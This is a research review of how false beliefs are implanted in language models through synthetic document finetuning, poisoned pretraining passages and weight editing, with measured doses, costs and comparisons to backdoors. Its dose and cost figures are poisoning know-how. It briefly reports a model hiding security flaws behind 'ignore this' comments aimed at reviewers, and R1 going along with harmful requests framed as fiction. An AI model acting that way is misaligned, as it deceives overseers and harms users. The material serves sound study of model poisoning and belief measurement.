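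Different tests can also give conflicting results about whether the same model believes a claim. Wang and colleagues finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve a physics problem, but when it read descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and had to decide which was true, it recognised that the inverse cube law was false. By the definition that Wang and colleagues started from, the model believes the claim only partly, since it behaves in accordance with it in some contexts and not in others.

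### Working out an implanted belief rate

The usual summary of these tests is the implanted belief rate, the share of scored answers that fit the implanted claim better than the true one. For open questions and related tasks, another language model acts as judge. If F answers fit the false claim, T fit the true claim and A are ambiguous, then

implanted belief rate = F / (F + T)

The formula leaves out the ambiguous answers because Slocum and colleagues discard them. The invented counts below, for 100 answers from each model, show how much this can matter.

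| | Fit the false claim (F) | Fit the true claim (T) | Ambiguous (A) | Implanted belief rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 32 | 20 | 48 / 80 = 60% |
| Model B | 48 | 12 | 40 | 48 / 60 = 80% |

Model B's rate is 20 percentage points higher than Model A's, yet it states the false claim no more often. The gap arises because Model B gives ambiguous answers in 20 cases where Model A gives the true one. Model B may well be less sure of the truth, but that isn't the same as believing the false claim. If the judge had been required to classify each of Model B's ambiguous answers as true or false, the model's rate could have been anywhere from 48% to 88%. Readers can calculate this range if a paper reports the numbers of true, false and ambiguous answers.

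Refusals have the same effect. On open questions about recent events, models often declined to answer because they took the event to be later than their training data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, refusals made up around 20% of answers from finetuned models and 50% from the original ones, and the rate was calculated from the rest. The two rates they compared therefore came from different sets of questions, and the original model's rate came from only half of the questions. Both groups of researchers disclose this. Refusals affect results for plausible recent events most, and would not explain a high rate for a claim about baking or physics.

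The same term has a stricter meaning with truth probes. Slocum and colleagues count a pair of statements only if the probe labels the implanted one true and the genuine one false. A probe that labelled each statement at random would score 25%, while a judge that sorted answers at random would score 50%.

### The honey replication

A more basic objection, from an independent replication, is that a language model may have no single belief about a subject to measure. It may instead have a collection of belief-like tendencies, which may be inconsistent with each other.

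The researcher chose the false claim that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. The sugar actually helps preserve honey by drawing water out of bacteria. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 10,000 documents that mentioned the claim, and the researcher finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on them for three epochs (30,000 exposures). Before finetuning, the model scored close to 0% on almost all tests. Afterward, it scored 60% on multiple-choice questions where the true answer could be missing, 48% on those that included the true answer, 78% on open questions and 52% on choosing between two accounts.

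These scores were fairly close to the researcher's estimate of what Wang and colleagues would have found for their least plausible claims after the same number of exposures. Each score is based on about 50 questions, so chance could move it by up to 14 percentage points either way. Chance could therefore explain the difference between 48% and 52%, but not the difference between 48% and 78%. The larger difference suggests that the model often accepted the claim when it had to produce its own answer, but less often when it was shown the true answer.

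The researcher then tried to get the same scores without training. Stating the claim in the system prompt worked only for multiple-choice questions where the true answer could be missing. Adding ten examples of answers that went along with common misconceptions helped on open questions. When the examples used blatant falsehoods instead, such as the claim that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, the untrained model beat the finetuned one on all four tests. The examples seemed to work as a hint to pretend, so the researcher told the model outright to pretend the claim was true, and it scored 100% on every test.

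A model that was only pretending to believe the claim would almost certainly have passed each of the four tests, so passing them is not evidence that the finetuned model believed it rather than pretended to. The model did learn something about the claim, since its scores rose from near zero.

One reply to the worry that a finetuned model is only pretending is that nobody told it to, so it is natural to assume that its answer to a plain question reflects whatever it has in place of beliefs. The researcher accepts this for models in ordinary use. But people who use the tests to develop better ways of implanting claims could end up choosing a method that works by teaching the model to play along.

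Slocum and colleagues provide a stronger reply in two experiments. In the first, they also told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that false claims were true. It did well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that included the true answer, but its scores fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained with SDF lost only a little under similar instructions, so they did not seem to be pretending in the same way. In the honey replication, however, the pretending model still scored close to 100% even with two added prompts that Wang and colleagues had used to push a model towards the truth. That replication used different claims and different prompts, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. Either result may have more to do with which of two conflicting instructions the model followed than with belief.

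The second experiment avoids this problem. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on artificial conversations in which the system prompt labelled the claims as false and told the model to pretend that they were true. They then removed the system prompt and asked their questions normally, and the model no longer expressed the false beliefs. What it had learned depended on the instruction to pretend, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger. A model trained with SDF states its implanted claim without any such instruction. (The separation was clean only for conversations. When Slocum and colleagues put the instruction to pretend into documents instead, training on them still implanted some of the claims.)

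This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend on request. The model could still be playing a role in every conversation. But if nothing could interrupt that role, the model would behave as if it held the belief, and on Dennett's view there would be no difference between the two.

In the replication, the researcher also proposed a better kind of test, which checks whether a model acts on a claim even when doing so conflicts with another of its goals. Developers train chat models to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe a claim might stop pretending when someone could get hurt. To test this, the researcher finetuned Llama on 10,000 documents presenting bleach as a good sports drink, then gave it questions from users who clearly intended to drink undiluted bleach. No version of the model endorsed the plan often. The highest score, about 20%,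 came from the model told to pretend.

That result is weak evidence about the method, because the finetuned model also did badly on open questions and on choosing between two accounts, so it had probably not learned the claim well. A commenter suggested that the model writing the documents may have been reluctant and produced self-contradictory texts. The commenter proposed instead implanting a claim that is harmless in itself but dangerous in combination with something else. For example, a model taught that a certain metal is lighter than air could be asked whether it is safe to jump off a building while holding a sheet of it.

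The underlying assumption that a model will drop a role to avoid harm may also be wrong. The researcher found that DeepSeek's R1 model went along with harmful requests in a scenario that its reasoning described as fictional. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a test of this assumption in which the model is told that its usual persona falsely believes chlorine gas is harmless. If the model is nothing more than that persona and cares about the user's safety, it should warn about the gas whatever the system prompt contains. If it is only predicting what the described character would say, it should call the gas safe.

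### A model that recites a claim but never uses it

Suppose a model answers "450°F" whenever someone asks what temperature to bake a cake at, but writes 350°F into every recipe and every oven program. It would do very well on open questions and multiple choice but fail every test of generality. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, it would not believe the false claim either, because its behaviour is consistent in only one kind of context.

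Slocum and colleagues compared models trained on 40,000 rewordings of a single description with models trained on 40,000 documents of many different kinds. The models trained on rewordings did much worse on tests of generality, but direct questions alone would not have revealed this, because both groups did about equally well on them.

A model can also use a claim that it rejects on reflection, unlike the model in the baking example, which asserts a claim that it never uses. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it, then instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, as if it expected them to keep reviewers away. Yet when it compared the claim with the truth, it almost always recognised the claim as false.

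The baking model is best described as having a stated belief (what a model says when asked directly) with very little depth. Whether that is enough depends on what the false claim is for. A person spreading a rumour about a company may need only the stated belief, because users will ask about the company by name. A developer who wants a model to plan around a false claim needs the belief to have depth.

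The baking model also resembles a backdoored one. It gives a fixed answer to a particular kind of question and otherwise behaves as it did before, so the direct question works almost like a trigger. One difference is that the original model had already learned an answer to that question, which the planted documents have to overcome. If a few hundred documents are ever enough to implant a false claim, they are more likely to produce a model that only states the claim when asked, like this one, than a model that also uses it in its recipes.

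## How many documents it takes to implant a claim

Nearly all the implanted claims described so far came from synthetic document finetuning (SDF), usually with 40,000 documents, which is 160 times the 250 that were enough for a backdoor. Most claims need far fewer than 40,000. The number needed depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with and on what a model has to do before researchers count it as believing it.

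### How synthetic document finetuning works

Wang and colleagues start from a description of a world in which the false claim is true. In one such world, cakes bake at 450°F and bakers put frozen butter in their batter. The researchers also prepare a matching description of the real world for their tests.

They reduce the false description to a list of key facts. For each key fact, a language model then does the following:

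1. It lists types of document that might naturally mention the fact, such as news articles or textbooks.
2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes several drafts of each proposed document.
4. It criticises each draft and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the description.

The target model then trains on the documents with the ordinary pretraining loss, as if they were more web text. The training data contain no questions and answers about the claim.

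Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step substantially increased belief. In June 2025 they added a correction. A bug had kept the description of the false world from reaching the model that wrote the drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of rewriting helped, while a second made no difference or did slight harm.

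In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it with LoRA at rank 64 on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At the higher price, 10,000 documents would cost about $20, so the cost is unlikely to deter anyone.

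A model trained only on documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up even when users ask about something else. One of the implanted claims was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval in the United States. After training, a model mentioned the drug when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson and when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

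Slocum and colleagues used two methods to make the model raise the subject unprompted less often. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents, and they started every synthetic document with a fixed tag, which they excluded from the training loss. The model therefore learns that text following the tag is about Relyvrio, but it doesn't learn to write the tag. Raising the subject unprompted becomes tied to the tag, which no user would type, much as a backdoor behaviour is tied to its trigger. The model still states the claim when someone asks an ordinary question without the tag.

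### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, which they divided into four classes by prior plausibility, meaning how likely the model found the claim beforehand.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
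| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the event in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of science or history |

The first class is a poor guide to how many documents a claim needs, because the original model often prefers the false version before any training. For the other three classes, training has to overcome something the model has already learned.

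The researchers sorted the claims using rules of thumb about how hard each would be to implant, so it would be circular to conclude from those categories alone that implausible claims are harder to implant. They therefore also took two measurements from the original model and checked how well each predicted the results of SDF. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results rather poorly. The probability it gave to the false options in multiple-choice questions did much better, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests, so plausibility does seem to matter.

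### From 500 documents to 40,000

Slocum and colleagues tested SDF with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000, models scored highly on subtle claims and on claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, both on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that included the true answer. Training on 40,000 implanted egregious claims more strongly and raised scores on the harder test of choosing between two accounts.

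Only four document counts were tested, so the threshold for a plausible claim could lie anywhere in a fivefold range. Training on more documents also meant more weight updates. At eight documents per batch, 40,000 documents give 5,000 updates, while 500 give about 60. A model trained on 500 documents might fail to believe a claim because the training set had too few different texts or because the model's weights hardly changed.

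A second experiment fixed the number of updates at 5,000 and varied the number of different documents. With 2,000 documents, the model trained on each one 20 times. For the more plausible claims, using fewer different documents did not make implantation less effective. Yet when the model trained on each document only once, 2,000 documents were at the bottom of the range where belief began to appear. For these claims, the number of exposures mattered more than the number of different documents, and repeating a small set could replace writing a large one.

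Repetition was a worse substitute for different documents when the claim was egregious. For the claim about code that reviewers skip, the implanted belief rate on open questions was 80% with 40,000 different documents, but 50% with 2,000 documents and the same amount of training. This may be because a model can lower its penalty on a repeated text by memorising the wording, which would leave less pressure to change what it has learned about the subject. The experiment did not test this explanation.

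The number of exposures needed also depends on how much of the model the training can change. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the LoRA rank from 64 to 1, leaving a sixty-fourth as many trainable values, one pass over the 40,000 documents was much less effective. Ten passes, or 400,000 exposures, restored strong belief. A threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is therefore specific to one method and set of training settings, and a different learning rate or batch size could well change it.

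Model size made little difference. Wang and colleagues implanted egregious claims into three Claude models of increasing capability, and belief stayed roughly constant. Results for OpenAI's models, and for a set of models that differed only in size, were flat or increasing on tests that showed the model both the true and the false version. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and also found that belief held up as size increased. This is mildly surprising, since more capable models might be expected to resist false claims more strongly. But these tests did not vary the number of documents, so the minimum needed could still change with size.

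In all of these experiments, the order of training also favoured the false claim. The model was trained on the true statements during its original pretraining and on the false ones afterwards. The false documents were mixed with a general sample of web documents, so few if any documents in this last stage supported the true claim.

### What the documents have to contain

The same number of documents can work well or badly depending on how they are written. Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set, in which some documents contradicted the description of the false world, some mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description and making them state the claim more clearly and directly each increased belief substantially, while making them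 more realistic mattered much less.

Removing contradictions from documents that contain many of them should help, because a contradictory document partly trains the model on the truth. But the starting set was poor, so this result doesn't show that a fairly consistent set would gain much from further editing. In the corrected result of Wang and colleagues, rewriting sound drafts brought a modest gain, which suggests that such a set might not gain much.

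Wang and colleagues provide further evidence that documents need not be genuine to implant a claim. They compared synthetic documents with real ones about true events after the knowledge cutoff, and the synthetic documents implanted the information about as well and sometimes better. A real news story need not repeat its central fact as often or as plainly as a document written to implant it.

Slocum and colleagues found that changing how credible their SDF documents looked made a negligible difference to belief. They cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who suggest that language models may learn during training to trust documents that look reliable over ones that do not. To test whether this affects SDF, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their final documents in several ways. One version attributed everything to real, well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones,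 and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility.

The two findings may be compatible. Within each of Slocum and colleagues' sets, the documents all supported the same claim and seemed about equally credible. No set contained both a credible document and a dubious one that contradicted it, which is where a learned preference for reliable sources would matter most. The experiment still shows that a person planting documents would gain little by inventing professors to endorse the claim, at least when the training data contains no opposing documents.

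Replacing technical language in the documents with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, mainly when the model had to judge between two technical accounts. This might mean that models learn more from text that sounds expert. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so Slocum and colleagues could not tell which change lowered belief.

Artificial conversations between a user and an assistant implanted claims as well as documents did when the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, the usual practice in finetuning, worked less well. Plain explanatory text that stated the claim with no fictional setting also did worse than documents, even with the same number of tokens.

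### False and true passages side by side

An outsider who plants documents on the web can't ensure that a model sees them last, without true statements alongside them. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied training data that contains both false and true passages about the same fact. The illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, inspired the study.

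The researchers chose settled facts and gave each a plausible wrong answer, which GPT-5 proposed and they checked. In the false versions, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, the capital of France is Marseille, and gold has the atomic number 78 instead of 79. The researchers put the true and the false version of each fact into many short passages, in the style of social media posts, encyclopaedia entries, news stories, forum posts and academic prose. The full collection has 147,884 passages on 212 subjects, but the training experiments used only 52 subjects to save computation.

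They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on only these passages. The false version made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages. Each run had about 12,000 weight updates, each on four sequences of up to 256 tokens. If the facts were evenly spread, each fact appeared in roughly 900 sequences.

Churina and colleagues define belief as a preference between two answers:

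ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive value means the model assigns the true answer a higher probability. They also had the models write answers, which they classified as correct, poisoned (matching the planted falsehood) or ambiguous. The table gives the share of poisoned answers across all four models. The third column gives a related measure for the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training. It is the difference in log-probability between the first token of the true answer and that of the false one, averaged over the 52 facts.

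| False share of the passages | Poisoned answers | Average difference, 3-billion model | Difference if the model matched the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | More than 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | Up to 64% | −7.3 | No lower limit |

The last column gives the difference predicted by the earlier Eiffel Tower sketch, which is log[(1 − f)/f] for a false share f. The measured values vary widely between facts and do not match the predictions closely, but they fall in the predicted order and change sign in about the predicted place. A false share of 10% left most facts intact, and 90% overturned most of them.

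(The abstract of *Layer of Truth* gives a stronger result, that over 55% of answers flipped at false shares of 50% to 100%. According to the detailed results, that holds only from 90% upwards.)

The runs also allow a rough comparison between the number of false passages and their share of the training data, which the researchers do not make. In the 3-billion-parameter model's run with only false passages, the average difference had reached −4.8 after 1,161 updates, when the model had read about 89 false sequences per fact. In the run with 10% false passages, the model had read about 87 false sequences per fact by the end, after 11,310 updates, but the difference was still between +3 and +4.

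Nearly the same number of false sequences therefore produced opposite results. A difference of −4.8 means odds of about 120 to 1 in favour of the false answer, while +3 means 20 to 1 in favour of the true one. The most likely reason is that the second model also read nearly 800 true sequences per fact. The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate fell during each run, so later false passages changed the weights less. It also relies on single runs and assumes an even spread of facts. Still, a gap of this size is hard to explain unless the true passages had some effect.

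Churina and colleagues report that preferences stayed stable for long periods and then switched rapidly. When all the passages were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 updates. They equate this with 100,000 tokens, but their appendix gives 1,024 tokens per update, which makes the total about a million, or 20,000 per fact. The abstract of an earlier version of *Layer of Truth* (2025) says such flips need only "minimal poisoned exposure". By the later version's figures, that exposure is something like 80 short sequences per fact, all of them false.

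A model may adopt a single false fact sooner. After 100 updates on purely false passages, or about eight sequences per fact, the 7-billion-parameter model explained that 5 × 6 is 25 because one is adding 5 to itself six times. However, this is one of a few examples selected for the paper, and the prompt had already supplied the wrong answer and asked for the reasoning behind it, so it is weak evidence of how often so few sequences are enough.

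Some facts were much more stable than others, and the same few were repeatedly among the most and least stable across model sizes and shares of false data. Churina and colleagues say that concrete, common facts shifted most and specialised or dated ones least. That would be the reverse of Slocum and colleagues' finding that claims contradicting basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. However, one of the most stable facts was that the cheetah is the fastest animal, which is a very common fact, so the pattern needs better evidence.

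The false answers carried over to other question formats. The researchers tested ten, including paraphrases, sentences to complete, true-or-false statements and requests for a one-word answer. After training, a model that used to say "puck" said "ball" when asked directly and gave the matching answer to the true-or-false version. It often ignored the required format for yes-or-no questions and requests for structured output, which suggests that training had damaged its ability to follow instructions. The researchers also varied the question formats in their training passages, so these tests may partly repeat the training data.

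The false claim transferred only partly to another language. As training went on, correct answers to the same questions became rarer in both English and Russian. The English answers increasingly repeated the planted claim, while more of the Russian answers were ambiguous.

The models' internal activations also suggest that the false claims were incompletely implanted. Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. For the question about the fastest animal, the poisoned 3-billion-parameter model favoured "cheetah" through its first 24 layers and switched to "tiger" only in the last ten or so of its 36. The pattern in the middle layers varied between facts, but whenever at least half of the passages were false, the main shift came late. For at least some facts, the model seems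 to have kept the true answer and learned to replace it just before output, which fits poorly with the paper's description of poisoning as overwriting the model's knowledge.

Replacing the poisoned model's activations at a late layer with those of a clean model also restored the true preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived, because activations close to the output contain most of the clean model's answer. Copying them largely supplies that answer to the poisoned model.

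These models had more wrong with them than a few false beliefs. Their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell severely, much more than after the same kind of training on unpoisoned data. Late in training, some of them could barely explain their answers, and one repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. No run in the paper mixed the false passages with a great deal of unrelated material, as a developer updating a model on new web text would.

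### One text shown a few times

Even one document can change a model measurably if training repeats it. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on single texts to see how far the effects spread. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, including plain true statements, exaggerations, falsehoods and randomly ordered words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which name a colour, a place, a job or a food. For example, one text makes false claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

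In each experiment, a model was going through ordinary finetuning or continued pretraining in batches of eight samples. The researchers replaced one sample in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches with the same text. Then they gave the model unrelated phrases on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and measured how much likelier the keyword had become:

priming score = average over the phrases of [p(keyword | phrase) after training / p(keyword | phrase) before training]

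After training on the hurricane text, the model completed the phrase about polluted water by saying that it is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. The model also applied the word to human skin and sand, although nothing in the text connects it to water, skin or sand. The effect was much weaker for phrases on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

Whether the keyword spread to other phrases depended on how surprising it was in its text. It usually spread if the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and hardly spread if the probability was higher. This pattern appeared in three families of models. It also held when the text appeared less often, down to one batch in 50, or 1 sample in 400. When the text appeared in one batch in 20, the pattern was already clear after the model had seen the text three times.

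Three showings of one text is the smallest dose discussed here, but its effect falls well short of belief and is better understood as a side effect of learning the text. A word whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a score of 100, yet the model still almost never writes it. Sun and colleagues did not test whether their models accepted what the texts said, and a model's describing water as vermilion does not show that it learned anything about joy.

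Surprising texts had more influence here, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims were harder to implant. These findings are compatible because they concern different effects. A surprising word produces a high loss, so training makes a larger correction, some of which may spill over into other contexts. Implanting a belief requires making the false answer more likely than a true one to which the model already assigns high probability, and a large initial correction may not be enough for that.

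Sun and colleagues did not establish a mechanism for the spread, but they showed that surprise helps cause it. They rewrote 48 of the texts that spread most, adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword less unexpected. This cut the priming score by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of weight changes cut the score by 96% and left memorisation largely intact. A model can therefore learn what a document says with very little effect on what it writes elsewhere.

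### What "few" means in each experiment

The table compares these doses for a single claim or text. The figures for Churina and colleagues are estimates based on the number of updates and the assumption that the facts were evenly spread.

| Source | Sign of success | Different planted texts | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, varied dose | Answers fit a false claim better than the true one | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | 2,000 to 10,000 |
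| Slocum and colleagues, fixed training | The same, for more plausible claims | 2,000 documents | 40,000 |
| Churina and colleagues, all passages false | The false answer becomes more probable than the true one | Up to about 90 short sequences | About 90 |
| Sun and colleagues | A keyword becomes more probable in related phrases | 1 short text | 3 to 40 |

The number of documents needed varies more than a thousandfold, and much of this variation must come from differences in how success is measured. Raising the probability of "vermilion" requires only a small change to the weights. Making "Marseille" more probable than "Paris" requires a larger one. A model passes an open question about Roman concrete only if it writes several sentences that fit the false account.

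Different measures of success can't fully explain why the two studies needed different amounts of text, because Slocum and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions that set the false answer directly against the true one. Their smallest dose, 500 documents, contained about 250,000 tokens on a single claim and was usually too small. Churina and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model had been trained on roughly a tenth as much text about each fact when it already strongly preferred the false answers on average. The models, training settings and claims also differed. Slocum and colleagues implanted whole descriptions with causes and consequences, while Churina and colleagues changed one short answer per fact and repeated it in many passages.

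## What an implanted claim carries over to

Planted documents can make a model repeat a false claim, but most user questions will be about something else. The effect the claim should have on those other answers depends on their distance from it, measured as the number of inferences in between. The table orders five kinds of question by distance, using the example claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

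| Kind of question | Example | Answer that fits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | What temperature should a cake bake at? | 450°F |
| Direct consequence | What heat precautions does a commercial bakery need? | Precautions suited to ovens at 450°F |
| Practical task | Make a web page with an example cake recipe | A recipe that gives 450°F |
| Estimate several steps away | How much should a bakery budget for equipment maintenance? | More, because hotter ovens wear out sooner |
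| Unrelated question | Anything that has nothing to do with baking | The same answer as before training |

Even a perfectly rational agent would change its distant answers less than its close ones. Suppose training changes how likely the agent finds a claim C, but not how likely it finds a consequence D if C is true or if C is false. Then

change in P(D) = change in P(C) × [P(D | C) − P(D | not C)]

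Suppose the agent's confidence in 450°F rises from 10% to 90%. If early oven wear is 80% likely at that temperature and 30% likely otherwise, its confidence in early wear should rise by 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percentage points. If early wear makes a larger maintenance budget 50 points more likely, and temperature affects the budget in no other way, its confidence in a larger budget should rise by only 20 points. The effect should therefore weaken with each inference in this chain. It is a fault if the effect weakens faster than the inferences justify, or if answers to unrelated questions change.

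### Restating the claim

Implanted claims carry over to other languages fairly well. Slocum and colleagues translated their open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and models trained only on English documents stated the false claims as readily as in English. Churina and colleagues found weaker transfer, with many ambiguous answers in Russian. Their models were at least ten times smaller and had learned one short answer per fact instead of a whole description. Either difference could explain the weaker transfer.

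Reversing a sentence can be harder for a model than translating it. Berglund and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on sentences about invented people, such as one that named a director and then the film she made. The models could name the film when asked about the director, but mostly failed to name the director when asked about the film. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse.

The training penalty helps explain it. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but nothing in the penalty for that sentence rewards the model for producing A after B. A rational agent would adjust both, because Bayes' rule ties them together:

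P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Synthetic documents probably avoid the problem more than they solve it, because the model generating them states each fact in many ways, so the two parts are likely to appear in both orders. A small set of near-identical documents would not provide this protection.

### Consequences, tasks and estimates

Early tests of whether a new fact changes a model's related answers used edited facts. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues studied what they called ripple effects, the other answers that should change when one fact does. For example, if an edit gives a person a new father, it should usually give them new siblings too. The editing methods they tried mostly failed to make these changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the model's context worked better.

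Slocum and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025, with questions further from the claim and with SDF as a third method. They implanted each of their 24 false claims in three ways:

- SDF used the standard 40,000 documents.
- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites the link between a subject and an object in the weights, such as the link from the best cake-baking temperature to 350°F.

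The three middle rows of the table above come from Slocum and colleagues' tests of the cake claim. In their published example of an estimate, the SDF-trained model used 450°F in its reasoning.

Across the 24 claims, SDF and prompting both produced high implanted belief rates on practical tasks, except for egregious claims. Both methods also affected estimates and answers about direct consequences. For example, implanting the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct weight editing largely failed on all three kinds of question, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest.

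AlphaEdit failed partly because it needs short, simple statements, while these claims came with several paragraphs of background. The researchers had to split each description into single sentences. A very short sentence, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", left out what the model needed to connect it with the others. A longer one made the edit less precise, because the activations that AlphaEdit uses to represent the subject also contain information from the preceding words. Making more edits per claim did not consistently help. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed story, but it is weaker evidence of how well AlphaEdit would implant a single isolated fact.

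The results for SDF are good evidence that models do more than recite the claim, but some questions were closer to the training documents than to the claim itself. One implanted claim was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. The description used to generate the training documents also stated that high-frequency trading firms build this effect into their algorithms. One practical task was to repair a high-frequency trading algorithm, and the request mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders at certain percentage levels. The SDF-trained model proposed adding the effect to the algorithm and cited the invented researcher who had supposedly discovered it. The model could have recalled this application from its training documents rather than inferred it from the claim.

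To test the same claim, Slocum and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF-trained model discussed the Fibonacci effect and estimated about $66 million. The prompted model also discussed it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which never used the claim. The judge considered the reasoning as well as the number, so a model could score well by mentioning the claim even if the claim barely changed its estimate.

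The implanted belief rate leaves out ambiguous answers, which are also likely to be more common for questions only distantly related to the implanted claim. For example, a budget estimate can easily reveal nothing about oven temperatures. A high rate on such questions may therefore be based on a minority of the answers.

Whether prompting and SDF get similar results also depends on how researchers score the answers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran versions of the same three tests on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. They counted an answer only if the model used the claim without citing the prompt in its answer or reasoning. With the claim in its prompt, the original model scored close to zero on every test because, although it often went along with the claim, it nearly always cited the prompt. Models trained with SDF on one claim each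 had no prompt to cite, and mostly used their claims as their own knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained a single model on documents about thousands of different claims, with the relevant claim stated in the prompt before each document, and tested it with new claims in the prompt. When a new claim contradicted the model's existing knowledge, the model used the claim to reason about direct consequences and estimates nearly as often as a model trained on that claim alone. On simple questions about new claims, the share of successful answers rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. A model can thus learn a general habit of treating claims in its prompt as its own knowledge, and apply it to claims that were not in its training documents. The habit was less reliable on practical tasks, where the model cited its prompt far more often.

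### Why varied documents matter

Whether a claim carries over depends heavily on how varied the training documents are. Slocum and colleagues changed the number of distinct prompts used to write the documents, in an experiment that included the earlier comparison between 40,000 rewordings and 40,000 varied documents. As the number of prompts increased, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but models used the claim much more in practical tasks and inferences.

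The researchers favour the explanation that varied documents force a model to connect the claim with more of what it knows. A model can predict 40,000 rewordings of one passage by learning that passage well, but to predict a recipe, a safety manual and a supplier's brochure, it has to produce the same temperature in three different settings. A more varied set is also more likely to include the situations used in the tests, so some of the improvement may come from having seen those situations in training rather than from inference. Researchers could separate the two effects by leaving one consequence of a claim out of every document and then asking the model about it.

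The format of the training text may matter too. *From Style to Facts*, a large set of finetuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, reports that knowledge generalised much better from questions and answers than from documents or articles. But Slocum and colleagues found that artificial conversations did at best about as well as documents. *From Style to Facts* also reports that numbers can be harder for a model to retain than categories, so a baking temperature would be a fairly demanding test case.

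The experiment on variety means that if a model trained on a small set of planted documents repeats the false claim when asked directly, this is very weak evidence that the claim affects its other answers. If 250 documents made a model say that cakes bake at 450°F, an evaluator would still have to ask it for a recipe to see whether it used that temperature.

A small set of documents can still be varied. In one sense, 250 documents written from 250 different prompts are more varied than 40,000 rewordings. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether so few varied documents are enough, because they kept the total at 40,000 in this experiment. The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents that they give elsewhere comes from questions about the claim itself, so a model could well need more documents before it uses the claim in its work.

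### Related beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for wider changes without relying on what a model writes. The independent researcher who found that SDF sometimes changed control beliefs used a truth probe to estimate the probability that Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters represented various statements as true. Each model had learned one of three egregious claims from 40,000 to 80,000 documents. One claim consisted of wrong instructions for baking cakes, another was that there was a new dwarf planet, and the third was that the results of mathematical expressions depend on one's location.

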